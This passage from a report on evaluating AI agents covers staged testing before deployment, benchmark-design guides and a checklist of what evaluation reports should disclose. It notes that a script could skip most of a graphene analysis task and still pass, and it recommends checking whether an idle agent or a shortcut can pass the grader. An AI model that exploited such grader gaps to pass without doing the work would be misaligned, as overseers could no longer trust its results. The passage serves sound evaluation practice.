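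These designs work best in sequence, starting with cheap tests and ending with trials on real customers. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review.

### What a report should disclose

Several guides from late 2026 respond to the benchmark faults described earlier. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026) stresses checking that the results support the claims made. Its example is a task in which an agent analyzes measurements of graphene, a form of carbon. According to the Korean summary, a script could skip most of the analysis and still get the final number right on all eight versions of the task, so Ghosh and colleagues added checks on the intermediate results. The logs also showed that, of 13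 failures by the model gpt-oss-120b, 11 had no results file and only two contained a wrong analysis.

Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, argues that tests should produce diagnostic information as well as an average score, and should use tasks that are difficult for the best current models. Such tasks are good for comparing models, but a shop that uses an agent also needs to test routine refunds, where it expects almost no mistakes.

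Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, sums up the design of an evaluation as choosing the claim, checking the grader, reporting uncertainty and deciding what to make public. Combined with the five fields in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit and the problems in the studies above, this advice suggests that a report should disclose:

- the claim that the test is meant to support, and the conditions it covers
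- the exact versions of the benchmark, model, harness, tools and grader, with all settings and time limits
- what the researchers reset, replayed or left live, and the dates of the runs
- the number of tasks and of runs per task, the uncertainty, and the formula behind any pass^k figure
- how the researchers checked the grader, including whether an idle agent or a shortcut can pass
- how many runs failed because of infrastructure, which OpenEnv's version of ThinkingBox reports separately but the original paper counts as agent failures
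- a breakdown of the other failures, with logs where it is safe to publish them
- the tokens, time and money used
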